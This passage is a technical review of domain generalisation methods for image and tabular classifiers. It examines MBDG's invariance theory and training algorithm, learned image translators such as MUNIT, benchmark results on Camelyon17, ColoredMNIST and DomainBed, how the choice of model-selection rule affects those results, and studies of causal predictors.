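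The gap is in the step that compares two predictors, one optimal under the constraints for all domains and the other optimal under the constraints for the training domains only. The proof assumes that the first predictor's risk is no higher than the second's. This would follow if the second also met the constraints in unseen domains. If it doesn't, its risk may be lower because it is optimised under fewer constraints.

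The typeface with the upside-down 6 gives a counterexample. Suppose the training domains contain rotations of up to 75 degrees and the full set contains every angle. A network can satisfy the training constraints and distinguish the two digits perfectly, so D̂ is zero. A predictor that is invariant at every angle cannot distinguish them, so P* is an error rate of one half if both digits are equally common. With a suitable distance d, all three terms of the bound can be arbitrarily small, but the gap remains one half.

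The missing assumption is that invariance in the training domains carries over to new ones. This isn't necessary when G is known, because one can generate images at every angle and check the constraint on them without collecting any rotated images. But if G is learned from three hospitals, it is a strong assumption to make about a fourth. Robey and colleagues do not expect learned models to capture the full variation across unseen domains.

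In the linear example, invariance can weaken quickly as the domains' values of s differ more. If the divergence is the mean squared difference between the two predictions, then at b = 0.31 it is 0.025 between domains with s = 1 and s = 3, but 0.30 between domains with s = 1 and s = 10.

The theorem also compares optimal values and does not bound the trained network's risk in a new domain. If one rule links image and label everywhere, ordinary training with unlimited data from the underlying distribution reaches P* without the constraint, but the resulting network could still fail on a stain absent from the data.

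The bound also does not account for errors in G, which the theory treats as exact. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, restates the claims for MBDG, again assuming covariate shift. Its chapter on the 2020 method lists as an open question how accurate a model of variation must be.

### The training algorithm

The practical algorithm uses a single multiplier λ for all domains. Each step works as follows:

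1. Take a batch of labelled images from the pooled training domains.
2. Generate a copy of each image in a random domain. With a known rotation, this means turning the image by a random angle.
3. Compute the ordinary loss on the originals and the average divergence between the predictions for each original and its copy.
4. Take a gradient step on the network's weights to reduce loss + λ × divergence.
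5. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(divergence − γ)), where η is the step size for the multiplier.

Suppose λ = 1, γ = 0.025 and η = 0.05, the default step size. If the divergence is 0.10, the network takes its step with λ = 1, and then λ rises by 0.05 × 0.075 to 1.00375. If the divergence in the next batch is 0.01, λ falls by 0.05 × 0.015 to 1.003. A thousand steps at a divergence of 0.10 would raise λ by 3.75, and reversing that increase at a divergence of 0.01 would take 5,000 steps.

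This rule helps with the problem that made other invariance penalties need a warm-up. An untrained network gives nearly the same output for every image, so its divergence is close to zero. The multiplier therefore falls, which lets training reduce the ordinary loss. The multiplier rises again only once the network has learned features that G changes.

Robey and colleagues prove convergence for a more demanding version of this alternation, in which each domain has its own multiplier and each network update comes close to fully minimising the objective. The permitted η is inversely proportional to the number of training domains, so the number of steps grows at least linearly with the number of domains. The practical algorithm instead takes a single gradient step for each network update and uses one multiplier for all domains. This multiplier controls only the average divergence, so small divergences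 in some domains can offset a large one in another.

The algorithm also uses different data from the theory. Since nobody has examples from the underlying distribution, it compares an image from one hospital with a version of that image from another. Robey and colleagues call this "completely equivalent" to a comparison with the underlying input. That is true for exact invariance, but two predictions that each differ slightly from a third can differ more from each other, so the margin no longer sets quite the same limit.

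### Augmentation and fixed penalties

Data augmentation gives each of these generated copies the label of its original and adds the loss on the copy to the training objective. MBDG uses labels only for the originals and directly compares the network's predictions for the original and the copy. If the network misclassifies an original, augmentation pulls the prediction for the copy towards the correct label, whereas MBDG's divergence term pulls it towards the incorrect prediction until the ordinary loss corrects the prediction for the original.

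When a network can classify every copy correctly and confidently, both approaches allow the same solution, since a predictor that is right at every angle is also invariant. They differ when a feature that G changes still helps to predict the label. In the linear example, suppose G transforms the data from s = 1 to s = 3 and vice versa, and augmentation trains on the originals and copies together. The best coefficient b is then 0.51, almost the same as the ERM value of 0.5. Even if b is estimated precisely, augmentation still uses the effect X2, because doing so lowers the average loss.

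A fixed penalty adds the divergence to the training loss, weighted by a constant w instead of an adjustable multiplier. The table compares the methods in the linear example, again with the mean squared difference as the divergence.

| Training on s = 1 and s = 3 | b | Divergence | Risk at s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.50 | 0.064 | 3.00 |
| Augmentation through G | 0.51 | 0.066 | 3.07 |
| Fixed penalty, w = 1 | 0.47 | 0.056 | 2.77 |
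| Margin of 0.025 | 0.31 | 0.025 | 1.93 |
| Exact G-invariance | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

A fixed weight of about 9.4 would give the same predictor as the margin of 0.025. The multiplier helps here by finding this weight during training, so the user chooses how much predictions may change instead of how heavily to penalise the change. For a neural network, whose objective is not convex, there may be no fixed weight that gives the same result. Robey and colleagues also point out that when the weight is fixed, learning theory gives guarantees only for the penalised sum, not for the loss or the divergence separately.

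They observed the difference on ColoredMNIST. When the test domain had reversed colours, the multiplier grew until the divergence fell to the margin. With a fixed weight, the divergence stayed well above it. But their pseudocode for the fixed penalty also includes the labelled loss on the generated copies, which MBDG leaves out. The comparison therefore changes two things, and the choice between a fixed and an adjustable weight may not explain all of the difference in accuracy.

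### Shifts outside the assumptions

ColoredMNIST violates the second assumption, as Robey and colleagues acknowledge, because the relation between colour and label changes between domains. A learned G turns a red 5 into a green one, and the constraint then makes the classifier ignore colour.

Ignoring colour works well when the test domain reverses the colours, but the theory does not explain this success. If colour agreed with the label 95% of the time in a new domain, a classifier that ignored colour would get at most 75% right, while one that used only colour would get 95%.

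*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes an experiment with the 2020 method that also ties colour to the label, but without this conflict. In training, the digits 0 to 4 had blue backgrounds and 5 to 9 had red ones. In the test set, all backgrounds were red. A classifier trained in the ordinary way misclassified almost all of the test digits from 0 to 4, and training with a learned model of background colour removed most of these errors. The digit's shape completely determines its label, so a classifier that ignores the background loses no information about the label.

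The assumptions also fail unless every label is equally common in all domains. In the chest X-ray data described earlier, pneumonia was far more common at one hospital than at the others. A function that made the other hospitals' images match that hospital's would have to add signs of pneumonia to images of healthy lungs. Similarly, for camera traps, a G that matches forest pictures to desert pictures might replace the animals along with the background.

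The second assumption also fails if a change removes information about the label, as infrared removes coat colour. If two species differ only in colour, a prediction that is certain under white flash should become uncertain in infrared, but exact G-invariance would make it equally uncertain under both.

If people label images by looking at them, they can test the second assumption directly. For example, a pathologist could diagnose a sample of slides before and after restaining, without knowing which are which. If the label comes from a biopsy or a later outcome, this test is not enough, because the change might remove a sign of disease that the pathologist does not recognise but a network could use.

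## Learning the transformation between domains, and what it gains

G-invariance requires a function G that changes an image's domain, but nobody has a formula for how a hospital's stain and scanner change a tissue image. Robey and colleagues therefore learn G from the training images. They use MUNIT, a network that separates an image's structure from its appearance and can redraw the structure with a different appearance.

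### How MUNIT redraws an image

*Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced MUNIT, a network that translates between two collections of images, such as leopards and house cats, without matching pairs. An encoder splits each image x into a content code c, which describes its spatial structure, and a style code e, which describes how that structure is rendered. A decoder turns the two codes back into an image. To redraw x, the network keeps c, replaces e with a random code e′ from a standard normal distribution, and decodes c and e′. In MBDG, e′ represents the domain, and the redrawn image is G(x, e′).

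Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

- Image reconstruction: decoding c and e should give back x.
- Content reconstruction: encoding the redrawn image should give back c.
- Style reconstruction: encoding the redrawn image should give back e′.
- Adversarial loss: a second network learns to tell redrawn images from real ones, and the decoder learns to make this difficult.

Without the style reconstruction loss, the decoder could ignore e′ and return the original image every time.

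The architecture largely determines what ends up in each code. The content encoder subtracts from each feature channel its mean over the image and divides by its standard deviation. The decoder then gives the channel a new mean and spread:

new value = γ(z − μ)/σ + β.

Here z is the old value, μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and a small network computes γ and β from e′. A tint over the whole image mainly changes the means and standard deviations, so it tends to end up in the style code. The outline of a cell nucleus is a pattern within the channels, which this step preserves.

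Huang and colleagues trained MUNIT on two separate image collections. Robey and colleagues instead use the pooled training images as both collections, so the network learns to map the pool to itself. Training therefore doesn't require labels showing which hospital each image came from. *Stain Consistency Learning* (2023), a paper on tissue images, lists the need for such domain labels among the reasons many methods for handling stain variation have not been widely adopted, along with the computation they require and concern about altered image content.

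### What the training images leave open

Huang and colleagues call translation without matching pairs ill-posed, and the linear example shows why. X1 and X2 − X1 are independent, so a translator can keep X1 as the content and redraw X2 − X1, or keep X2 − X1 and redraw X1. Either way, it can reconstruct every input exactly and produce redrawn inputs with the same distribution as the training pool. The four losses therefore cannot distinguish between the two translators.

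The predictor depends heavily on what the translator redraws. If it redraws X2 − X1, G-invariant linear predictors can use only X1, and the best one is the causal predictor, which has a risk of 2 in every domain. If it redraws X1, they can use only X2 − X1. With training domains at s = 1 and s = 3, the best such predictor is ½(X2 − X1), which has a risk of 4 at s = 10.

Something other than the training data must settle this choice. *Measuring the Biases and Effectiveness of Content-Style Disentanglement* (2020) notes that MUNIT places no strict constraints on its codes and that the split comes from the design of the network and its losses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes the content code as containing features such as the image's label, but none of the four losses uses labels, so this is an assumption, though a reasonable one when the domains differ in colour.

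The training images also limit the range of appearances that G can produce. The adversarial loss penalises redrawn images that look unlike the training pool, which discourages G from producing stains that none of the training hospitals uses. Robey and colleagues report that their translators often generate images from new domains, but their only evidence is sample pictures. G may still help at a new hospital without reproducing its stain, because a network that has to ignore the differences between three stains may come to rely on the shapes of nuclei, which a fourth stain also leaves intact.

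### Results on tissue slides and satellite images

The table gives test accuracy on Camelyon17 and on FMoW, a WILDS dataset of about 500,000 satellite images for classifying land use.

| Method | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.3 ± 9.9% | 51.3 ± 0.4% |
| IRM | 60.9 ± 15.3% | 51.1 ± 0.4% |
| CORAL | 59.2 ± 15.1% | 49.6 ± 0.4% |
| MBDG | 94.8 ± 0.4% | 52.3 ± 0.5% |

On Camelyon17, Robey and colleagues tried three learning rates and chose the one with the highest accuracy on the benchmark's validation hospital, which supplies neither training nor test images. They then trained the network ten times with the chosen settings. They used the same network, optimiser and hyperparameter search as Koh and colleagues, and took the figures for the other methods from that work. On FMoW, they also selected models using validation data from outside the training domains.

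The gain of 21.5 percentage points on Camelyon17 is far larger than the standard deviation of 0.4 between runs. But all the runs use the same test hospital, and the whole dataset comes from 50 slides, an average of ten per hospital. The standard deviation therefore does not measure how much accuracy would vary between new hospitals.

ERM's standard deviation of 9.9 shows that networks trained on the same images with the same settings can do well or badly at the test hospital. The training data therefore do not determine how heavily a network relies on colour. In a new ERM run for *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), accuracy was 96.6% on held-out patches from the training hospitals and 78.7% and 67.3% at the two other hospitals. That run used only data from the training hospitals to choose the stopping point, and the high accuracy on those data did not reveal the drop.

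To see what a learned G contributes, Robey and colleagues replaced it with standard image changes and kept the constraint on predictions. They tried changing colour, changing brightness and contrast, and three versions of RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen edits such as rotations or inverted colours. They report that these replacements performed well but that the learned G was the most accurate. Some of the gain over ERM therefore comes from requiring stable predictions under fairly crude changes, without any model of how hospitals differ.

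MBDG's predictions changed little between the original and redrawn training images, while those of ERM and IRM changed much more. Since MBDG is trained for this stability, the result confirms that the optimisation worked but does not show that the stability caused the higher accuracy.

The one-point gain on FMoW is small, though probably not due to chance variation between training runs. The test images come from later years than the training images, and land use can look different across years and regions for many reasons. Changing the tint of a satellite image does not reproduce differences such as those between one region's houses and another's. Robey and colleagues attribute the large gain on Camelyon17 to the translator's ability to vary colour and brightness, which is consistent with the small gain on FMoW.

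### Coloured digits

Each of the three ColoredMNIST domains served as the test domain in turn. The columns are named after the share of test-domain images whose colour code matches the label.

| Method | 90% match | 80% match | 10% match | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.0% | 50.1% | 10.0% | 36.7% |
| IRM | 46.7% | 51.2% | 23.1% | 40.3% |
| DANN, best earlier method | 49.9% | 62.1% | 10.0% | 40.7% |
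| Augmentation through G | 72.0% | 50.7% | 22.5% | 48.3% |
| Fixed penalty | 73.3% | 73.7% | 27.2% | 58.1% |
| MBDG with labelled copies | 72.7% | 71.4% | 33.2% | 59.0% |
| MBDG | 73.7% | 68.4% | 63.5% | 68.5% |

The selection rule explains much of the earlier methods' poor performance. Robey and colleagues used hold-one-out cross-validation, which trains on all but one of the training domains, measures accuracy on the one left out, and repeats this for each training domain. When the test domain is the one with a 90% match, the two training domains have matches of 80% and 10%. A network that learns to use colour in one of them gets only 10% or 20% right in the other, whereas a network that has learned nothing gets about 50%. The rule therefore tends to select settings under which ERM learns nothing, which would explain its accuracy of 50.0%.

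When the test domain has a 10% match, the rule errs in the other direction by selecting networks that rely on colour. Colour helps predict the label in both training domains, so these networks score higher in validation, but they get 10% right in the test domain. MBDG avoids this because every margin in its search rules out heavy reliance on colour. If a classifier follows colour with 85% confidence and G changes the colour of half the images, the average divergence is about 0.6, which is 24 times the loosest of those margins.

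G supplies information that the training data lack. When both training domains have similar correlations, they give no sign that the correlation will later reverse. MUNIT changes colour because of its architecture, so the constraint discourages the classifier from using colour. If the task were to recognise colour and shape were the spurious feature, the same translator would remove the one reliable feature.

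The ablations support the constraint more clearly than the adjustable multiplier. The fixed-penalty version also differs from MBDG by training on labelled copies. Adding labelled copies to MBDG lowers accuracy in the reversed domain from 63.5% to 33.2%, close to the fixed-penalty version's 27.2%. Most of the gap between MBDG and the fixed-penalty version therefore seems to come from the labelled copies. Cross-validation may explain some of the rest, since it chose the fixed weight from values between 0.5 and 10 and here favours a weak penalty.

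The reason labelled copies do so much harm is less clear. If the translator picked colours at random, colour would match the label in 67.5% of the combined originals and copies, and shape would match it in 75%. The best classifier for those images would therefore follow shape and reach 75% accuracy in the reversed domain, but augmentation alone reached 22.5%. Either the translator often left the colour unchanged, or the network learned colour first and then did not learn shape well enough.

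### Whether the margin on Camelyon17 has survived

In the 2021 comparison, the ERM networks trained only on stains from the three training hospitals. Researchers have since tested simpler ways to add stain variation. *Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* uses prior knowledge to randomise only the spurious differences between domains and keep those that help prediction. In camera-trap images, it treats low-level background variation as spurious but keeps the habitat, which helps to predict the species.

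Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)*, a web page that collects published results, lists 92.1% for ERM with targeted augmentation and 94.6% for ContriMix, a later augmentation method. It lists 93.3% for MBDG, lower than the original 94.8%. Wizwand's *Classification on Camelyon17 (test)* lists 90.2% for an ERM network with tuned hyperparameters. These figures are second-hand, and the 90.2% would not be comparable if the tuning used the test hospital. If they are correct, MBDG leads well-tuned or augmented ERM by a few points instead of more than twenty.

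Hong (2026), in *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees*, changes an image's stain parameters in the direction that makes classification harder, much as the 2020 model-based methods did with learned conditions. Statistics from several centres set the limit on these changes. The table gives accuracy over five runs on the WILDS version of Camelyon17.

| Method | Slide-level accuracy |
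|---|---|
| ERM | 63.9 ± 11.3% |
| RandStainNA, a random stain augmentation | 85.2 ± 6.7% |
| HED-strong, another stain augmentation | 88.4 ± 7.3% |
| Adversarial stain augmentation | 93.9 ± 1.6% |

These figures are for slides, so they are not directly comparable with MBDG's accuracy on patches. Changing stain parameters, without a learned image translator, still raised accuracy by 30 points over ERM. Hong also claims coverage guarantees for unseen centres, based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. As explained earlier, the inequality gives only very weak guarantees for new hospitals when there are only a few to learn from.

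Networks pretrained on large collections of tissue images start with much higher accuracy. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies of the classes, for two pretrained models on a Camelyon task. Training against stain and scanner differences raised Phikon-v2 from 95.5% to 96.5% and lowered UNI2-h from 98.5% to 98.3%. The task may not use the WILDS split, so these figures do not show that either model beats MBDG at the same test hospital. But they leave little room for a learned translator to improve accuracy on this task.

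MBDG outperformed plain ERM by a large margin on this dataset, but that is weak evidence for learning G. Stain is a well-understood source of variation, and a few parameters can describe much of it. The case for a learned translator is stronger where nobody can describe the differences in appearance between domains so simply.

### When the translator changes the label

Changing stain parameters alters an image's colours but cannot add tumour cells, whereas a learned translator can alter any part of the image. The translator's losses do not prevent alterations that change the image's correct label.

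Suppose half the patches at each of two hospitals show tumour. A translator could turn every tumour patch from the first hospital into a healthy patch from the second, and every healthy patch into a tumour patch. The translated images would match the second hospital's distribution, and translating them back would restore the originals, so all of MUNIT's losses could be at their minimum. The architecture makes this swap unlikely, because the decoder has to generate the translated image from the original image's content code.

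If label frequencies differ between two hospitals, a translator cannot match their images exactly without changing some labels. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes how the frequencies could differ for tissue slides, since one hospital might mainly do preventive examinations while another treats breast cancer and sees far more metastases. Matching the Mount Sinai and NIH chest X-rays exactly would require adding or removing signs of pneumonia in at least 33 of every 100 images.

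Mapping the pool to itself, as Robey and colleagues do, avoids this requirement because the two collections have the same label frequencies. Stain and tumour can still be correlated within the pool, and the redrawn images have to show the same correlation. The losses allow the translator to achieve this either harmlessly, by giving tumour patches the cancer hospital's stain more often, or by altering the tissue to suit the stain it has drawn.

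The harm to the classifier depends on which images change class when translated. Suppose the translator changes the class of one image in twenty at random, and the classifier makes every prediction with 99% confidence. The average divergence is then about 0.23, nine times MBDG's default margin of 0.025. The classifier could meet the margin by lowering its confidence to 74%, without changing any answers. If the translator instead always erases small tumours, the constraint pushes the classifier to treat them like healthy tissue. MBDG's 94.8% accuracy on real patches suggests that its translator did not often change an image's class, but an average could hide such errors on small tumours.

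### Generated styles and replaced parts

Recent methods start from models that have seen far more than the training domains. A text-to-image diffusion model generates a picture from a description by removing noise step by step, and it can draw styles that no training domain contains. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization*, use one when only a single training domain is available:

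1. For each class, learn a vector that takes the place of the class name in "a photo of a …", so that the diffusion model reproduces the class as it appears in the training images.
2. Start a memory bank with a few styles described in words.
3. Learn a vector for a new style, with one loss to make it unlike the styles in the bank and another to keep the class recognisable.
4. Add the new style to the bank and repeat, then train the classifier on the original and generated images.

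The class loss addresses the label problem by penalising generated images that no longer resemble their class. It compares each image with the learned class vector, so it is only as reliable as the pretrained model's representation of the class. This may be good enough for ordinary objects, but a model trained mostly on everyday pictures may not capture the details that distinguish a tumour from healthy tissue.

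The style loss does not match its description as printed. It is

L_style = Σ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the estimated probability that the image belongs to style i, and the probabilities over the existing styles sum to 1. With two existing styles, an image halfway between them has a loss of −1.39, while an image that belongs to one of them with 99% probability has a loss of −4.62. Minimising this loss therefore favours images that clearly belong to an old style. The formula may simply have the wrong sign. Xu and colleagues report better results than earlier methods for a single training domain.

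A generated picture can also differ from a real one in ways that affect the classifier. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) review these differences in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* and describe three ways to produce training data with generative models: creating whole scenes, inserting objects into real scenes, and translating existing images. In one study they cite, adding many simulated pictures of military vehicles to a small set of real ones improved detection, and more variety among the simulated pictures improved it further.

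Their review also covers methods that skip image generation. MixStyle, for example, mixes the means and variances of feature channels between images from different training domains. MUNIT's decoder replaces these same statistics, but MixStyle changes them inside the classifier. According to Hofmeijer and colleagues, such methods take less computation and distort the content less. Like MUNIT, MixStyle depends on the variety in the training images.

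Another approach replaces parts of an image instead of its style. *Rank2Replace* (Feng, Liao and Lin, 2026) uses a pretrained network to divide each image into up to seven regions and describe each region by a list of numbers. A vision-language model, which processes both pictures and text, ranks the regions by how useful they are for a task that people have described in words. During training, the method keeps the image's label and top-ranked region, and replaces each of the other regions with the region of the same rank from a randomly chosen image. For example, a picture of a waterbird may keep its bird but receive a background from a picture of a landbird.

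The table gives averages over four image datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA.

| Training on the same image regions | Average accuracy over groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.7% | 47.8% |
| Regions in ranked order | 76.0% | 55.5% |
| Rank2Replace | 80.4% | 65.3% |
| Rank2Replace with IRM | 82.0% | 72.7% |

Ranking alone accounts for almost half of the gain in average accuracy and over 40% of the gain in worst-group accuracy. Deleting low-ranked regions came within 0.9 points of Rank2Replace's average accuracy and 2.9 points of its worst-group accuracy. When Feng and colleagues replaced the model's ranking with a random one, performance fell substantially. Most of the benefit thus comes from knowing which region matters, and that knowledge comes from the vision-language model and the written task description. The last row also requires an environment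 label for each image, which another vision-language model query can supply.

The method does not preserve the label if the top-ranked region lacks the evidence for it, and it does not remove a spurious feature inside that region. The second problem may explain its weak result on CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour and the spurious feature is gender. Its worst-group accuracy there was 60.9%, compared with 84.1% for retraining the last layer on balanced groups. Hair and face can fall into the same region, and then replacing whole regions cannot separate hair colour from gender.

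## Comparisons with ordinary training on standard benchmarks

Most of the results so far come from the papers that proposed the methods, each with its own networks, data and tuning. A new method can beat ordinary training (ERM) because its inventors used a larger network or tuned it more carefully. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed in 2020 to remove these differences, and found that ordinary training performed about as well as any other method.

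### Seven datasets and an equal search

| Dataset | What the classifier recognises | Domains |
|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | Low or high digits | 3 relations between colour and label |
| Rotated MNIST | Digits | 6 angles, from 0° to 75° |
| VLCS | Objects | 4 collections of photographs |
| PACS | Objects | Photographs, art, cartoons, sketches |
| Office-Home | Everyday objects | Art, clip art, product pictures, photographs |
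| Terra Incognita | Animals | 4 camera traps |
| DomainNet | Objects | 6 styles, from photographs to quick drawings |

DomainBed holds out each domain in turn, trains on the others, and averages the accuracies on the held-out domains. It tries each method with 20 random hyperparameter settings per held-out domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole study three times with new hyperparameter draws, starting weights and data splits, so their error bars reflect chance variation in the hyperparameter search as well as in training. The first version compared nine methods and required training 45,900 networks.

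An equal number of hyperparameter draws still favours ERM slightly, because it has fewer settings to search. EQRM, for example, adds the quantile level, the length of its ERM warm-up and a second learning rate, which must all be tuned within the same 20 draws.

These comparisons also use a strong version of ERM. On all datasets except the two made from MNIST, it starts from ResNet-50, a large standard image network, and trains on images with random crops, flips and colour changes, with one in ten turned grey. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz think of such augmentation as removing features. Training on the same cartoon in several tints makes a network less likely to rely on the tint, so ERM already gets some of the benefit that model-based training would get from a learned G.

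### Three rules for choosing a model

A learner in domain generalisation has no validation data from the test domain, so it needs another way to choose hyperparameters. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that this choice is part of the learning problem and that a method without a rule for it is incomplete. They compared three rules:

- Training-domain validation sets aside 20% of each training domain and picks the network with the highest accuracy on this pooled data. It assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.
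- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation is the rule used for MBDG on ColoredMNIST. It picks the settings with the highest average accuracy on the left-out training domains, then retrains with them on all the training domains. It assumes that the domains come from one distribution over domains and that average performance is the goal.
- Test-domain validation uses labelled data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid benchmark, but it indicates what better selection might achieve. They allowed one look per draw of hyperparameters and did not let the rule choose when to stop training.

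The linear example shows how much can depend on the rule. Suppose V-REx is trained on domains with s = 1 and s = 3 and tested on a domain with s = 10.

| Penalty weight β | Average risk, training domains | Risk at s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 1.12 | 1.97 |
| 1,000 | 1.66 | 1.73 |

Training-domain validation on the average risk selects β = 0, which reduces V-REx to ERM. Test-domain validation selects β = 1,000. Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation cannot select β, because leaving out one of two domains leaves a single risk, whose variance is zero whatever β is. ColoredMNIST has the same problem because it has two training domains for each test domain.

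An invariance penalty sacrifices some average performance in the training domains to protect performance in other domains. Selecting models by their average performance in the training domains therefore tends to favour a penalty weight near zero. When a benchmark that selects models this way finds that penalties do no better than ERM, the selection rule is partly responsible for the result.

### What DomainBed found in 2020

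The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets in the July 2020 preprint. The MMD method matches feature distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy.

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| GroupDRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
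| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |

No method beat ERM by more than one point under any of the rules. ERM also beat the best previously published results on four datasets, including Office-Home, where it scored 67.5% against 65.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that the larger network, the augmentation and careful tuning were responsible, since most earlier work on PACS and VLCS had used a smaller network. They did not claim to have refuted the earlier methods, which might also improve with these changes.

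ColoredMNIST, an artificial dataset, distorts these averages. With test-domain validation, IRM averages 70.2% across the dataset's three test domains and ERM averages 58.5%. On the other six datasets, IRM averages 69.0% and ERM 70.7%, so IRM's small lead in the last column comes entirely from ColoredMNIST. MMD's lead in the middle column also disappears without it.

IRM's advantage over ERM on ColoredMNIST also depends on the model-selection rule. Under training-domain validation, IRM scores 51.8% and ERM scores 52.0%. IRM's penalty can make a network ignore colour, but training-domain validation does not select the settings that produce this effect.

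On Terra Incognita's camera-trap images, the choice of model-selection rule affects accuracy more than the choice of training method. Switching from training-domain to test-domain validation raises ERM's accuracy from 47.2% to 52.7%, whereas MMD, the best of the nine methods under training-domain validation, beats ERM by only 2.1 points.

### EQRM's scores and their error bars

Eastwood and colleagues added EQRM to this comparison in 2022 but left out the two MNIST datasets. They ran EQRM themselves, with three repetitions of 20 draws, and copied the other methods' results from DomainBed's tables of October 2020. The first column of numbers below gives the averages they report under training-domain validation. The standard errors combine the errors of the five datasets as if those errors were independent.

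| Method | Average accuracy | Standard error | Without DomainNet | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.3% | 0.4 | 68.9% | 65.0% |
| EQRM | 64.1% | 0.2 | 69.9% | 65.1% |
| CORAL | 64.6% | 0.2 | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| V-REx | 61.9% | 0.6 | 69.0% | 62.5% |
| IRM | 61.6% | 0.8 | 68.5% | 60.6% |

EQRM's lead of 0.8 points over ERM is about twice the standard error of the difference, and CORAL's lead of 1.3 points is nearly three times its standard error. This would normally be moderate evidence, but each standard error comes from only three repetitions, so a 95% confidence interval for a single mean extends 4.3 standard errors either way instead of the usual two. CORAL's lead over EQRM could easily be due to chance.

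EQRM outperforms ERM by one point on both PACS and Office-Home, which is more than three standard errors in each case. Nearly all of the Office-Home lead comes from clip art, where EQRM scores 56.0% and ERM 52.4%. EQRM's largest lead is 1.7 points, on Terra Incognita, but this is smaller than the uncertainty of ERM's score there.

V-REx and IRM appear clearly worse than ERM mostly because of DomainNet, where they score 33.6% and 33.9% and ERM scores 40.9%. Their standard errors there are close to three points, so the repetitions must have differed widely. Without DomainNet, V-REx is level with ERM and IRM is 0.4 points behind.

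Differences between two editions of DomainBed give another measure of the noise. On these five datasets, ERM averaged 63.8% in July 2020 and 63.3% in October, while CORAL rose from 64.1% to 64.6%, so CORAL's lead over ERM grew from 0.3 points to 1.3. Changes to the code, as well as chance, may have contributed. ERM's score moved by more than half of EQRM's lead, although the method was the same in principle. Eastwood and colleagues did not rerun ERM alongside EQRM, so such differences could also affect their comparison.

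With test-domain validation, EQRM's lead shrinks to 0.1 points. ERM gains 1.7 points from this rule, mostly on Terra Incognita, while EQRM gains 1.0. The 20 draws for ERM therefore included networks about as good as EQRM's, but training-domain validation did not select them. If EQRM's advantage is real, it may come from making a good network easier to select rather than making a better one possible.

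### How selection changes the result on PACS

The MBDG paper uses leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, while Eastwood and colleagues report results with training-domain validation in their main comparison. The table lists the ERM scores on PACS.

| Published in | Selection rule | ERM on PACS |
|---|---|---|
| DomainBed, July 2020 | Leave-one-domain-out | 83.3% |
| DomainBed, July 2020 | Training-domain validation | 85.7% |
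| DomainBed, July 2020 | Test-domain validation | 87.1% |
| MBDG paper, 2021 | Leave-one-domain-out | 83.0% |
| EQRM paper, 2022 | Training-domain validation | 85.5% |

MBDG scores 85.6%, which is 2.6 points above ERM when both use the same model-selection rule. Selecting the ERM model by training-domain validation instead raises its score by about 2.4 points, to within about 0.2 points of MBDG's.

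The MBDG paper compares MBDG and ERM fairly, in that it selects both by leaving out a domain. But training-domain validation is an equally legitimate way to select ERM models, and it gives better results on PACS. MBDG's 85.6% is no better than what ERM can reach this way, without data from the test domain. MBDG might also improve under training-domain validation, so the scores do not show that its advantage would disappear. For the same reason, EQRM's 86.5% on PACS does not show that it is better than MBDG.

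One likely reason for ERM's lower score is that leave-one-domain-out cross-validation chooses hyperparameters using networks trained on only two of the three training domains, whereas the final network trains on all three. Hyperparameters that suit a network trained on photographs and cartoons may not suit one that also trains on sketches.

### Causal features in tables of data

Causal predictors are easier to test on tables of measured variables than on images, because researchers can try to identify which variables cause a label but cannot list which pixels do. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, tested such predictors on 16 tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they sorted the variables by whether each plausibly causes the label. They then trained predictors on the causal variables alone, on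 a wider set of arguably causal variables, and on all available variables, and tested each predictor in the training domain and in a different one.

In all 16 tasks, the predictors that used all variables were more accurate than those that used only causal ones, both in the training domain and in the new domain. The causal predictors also lost at least as much accuracy when they moved to the new domain. Methods designed to exploit causal structure across domains did no better than ordinary predictors trained on the same causal variables.

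The lower accuracy in new domains is unsurprising if the shifts were moderate. In the linear example, ERM beats the causal predictor whenever s, the noise in the effect, is below 2m + 2, where m is the average of s in training. The causal predictor is therefore better only when the noise is more than double its training average.

The drop in accuracy is more damaging to the causal argument. If only s changed, the causal predictor's risk would stay the same. Suppose instead that s = 1 everywhere and the label noise variance, var(NY), rises from 2 in training to 4 in the new domain. The causal predictor's risk then rises from 2 to 4, while ERM's rises from 0.67 to 0.89. ERM is both more accurate and more stable, which is the pattern Nastl and Hardt found.

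One objection is that the researchers had to decide for themselves which variables were causes, but their results held when they checked the effect of misclassifying some of them. A deeper objection is that the theory guarantees stability only if the data include all relevant causes and the label depends on them in the same way everywhere. A survey that records education and age but not health violates the first condition when it is used to predict employment. The results therefore don't contradict the theory, but the theory rarely applies to data of this kind.

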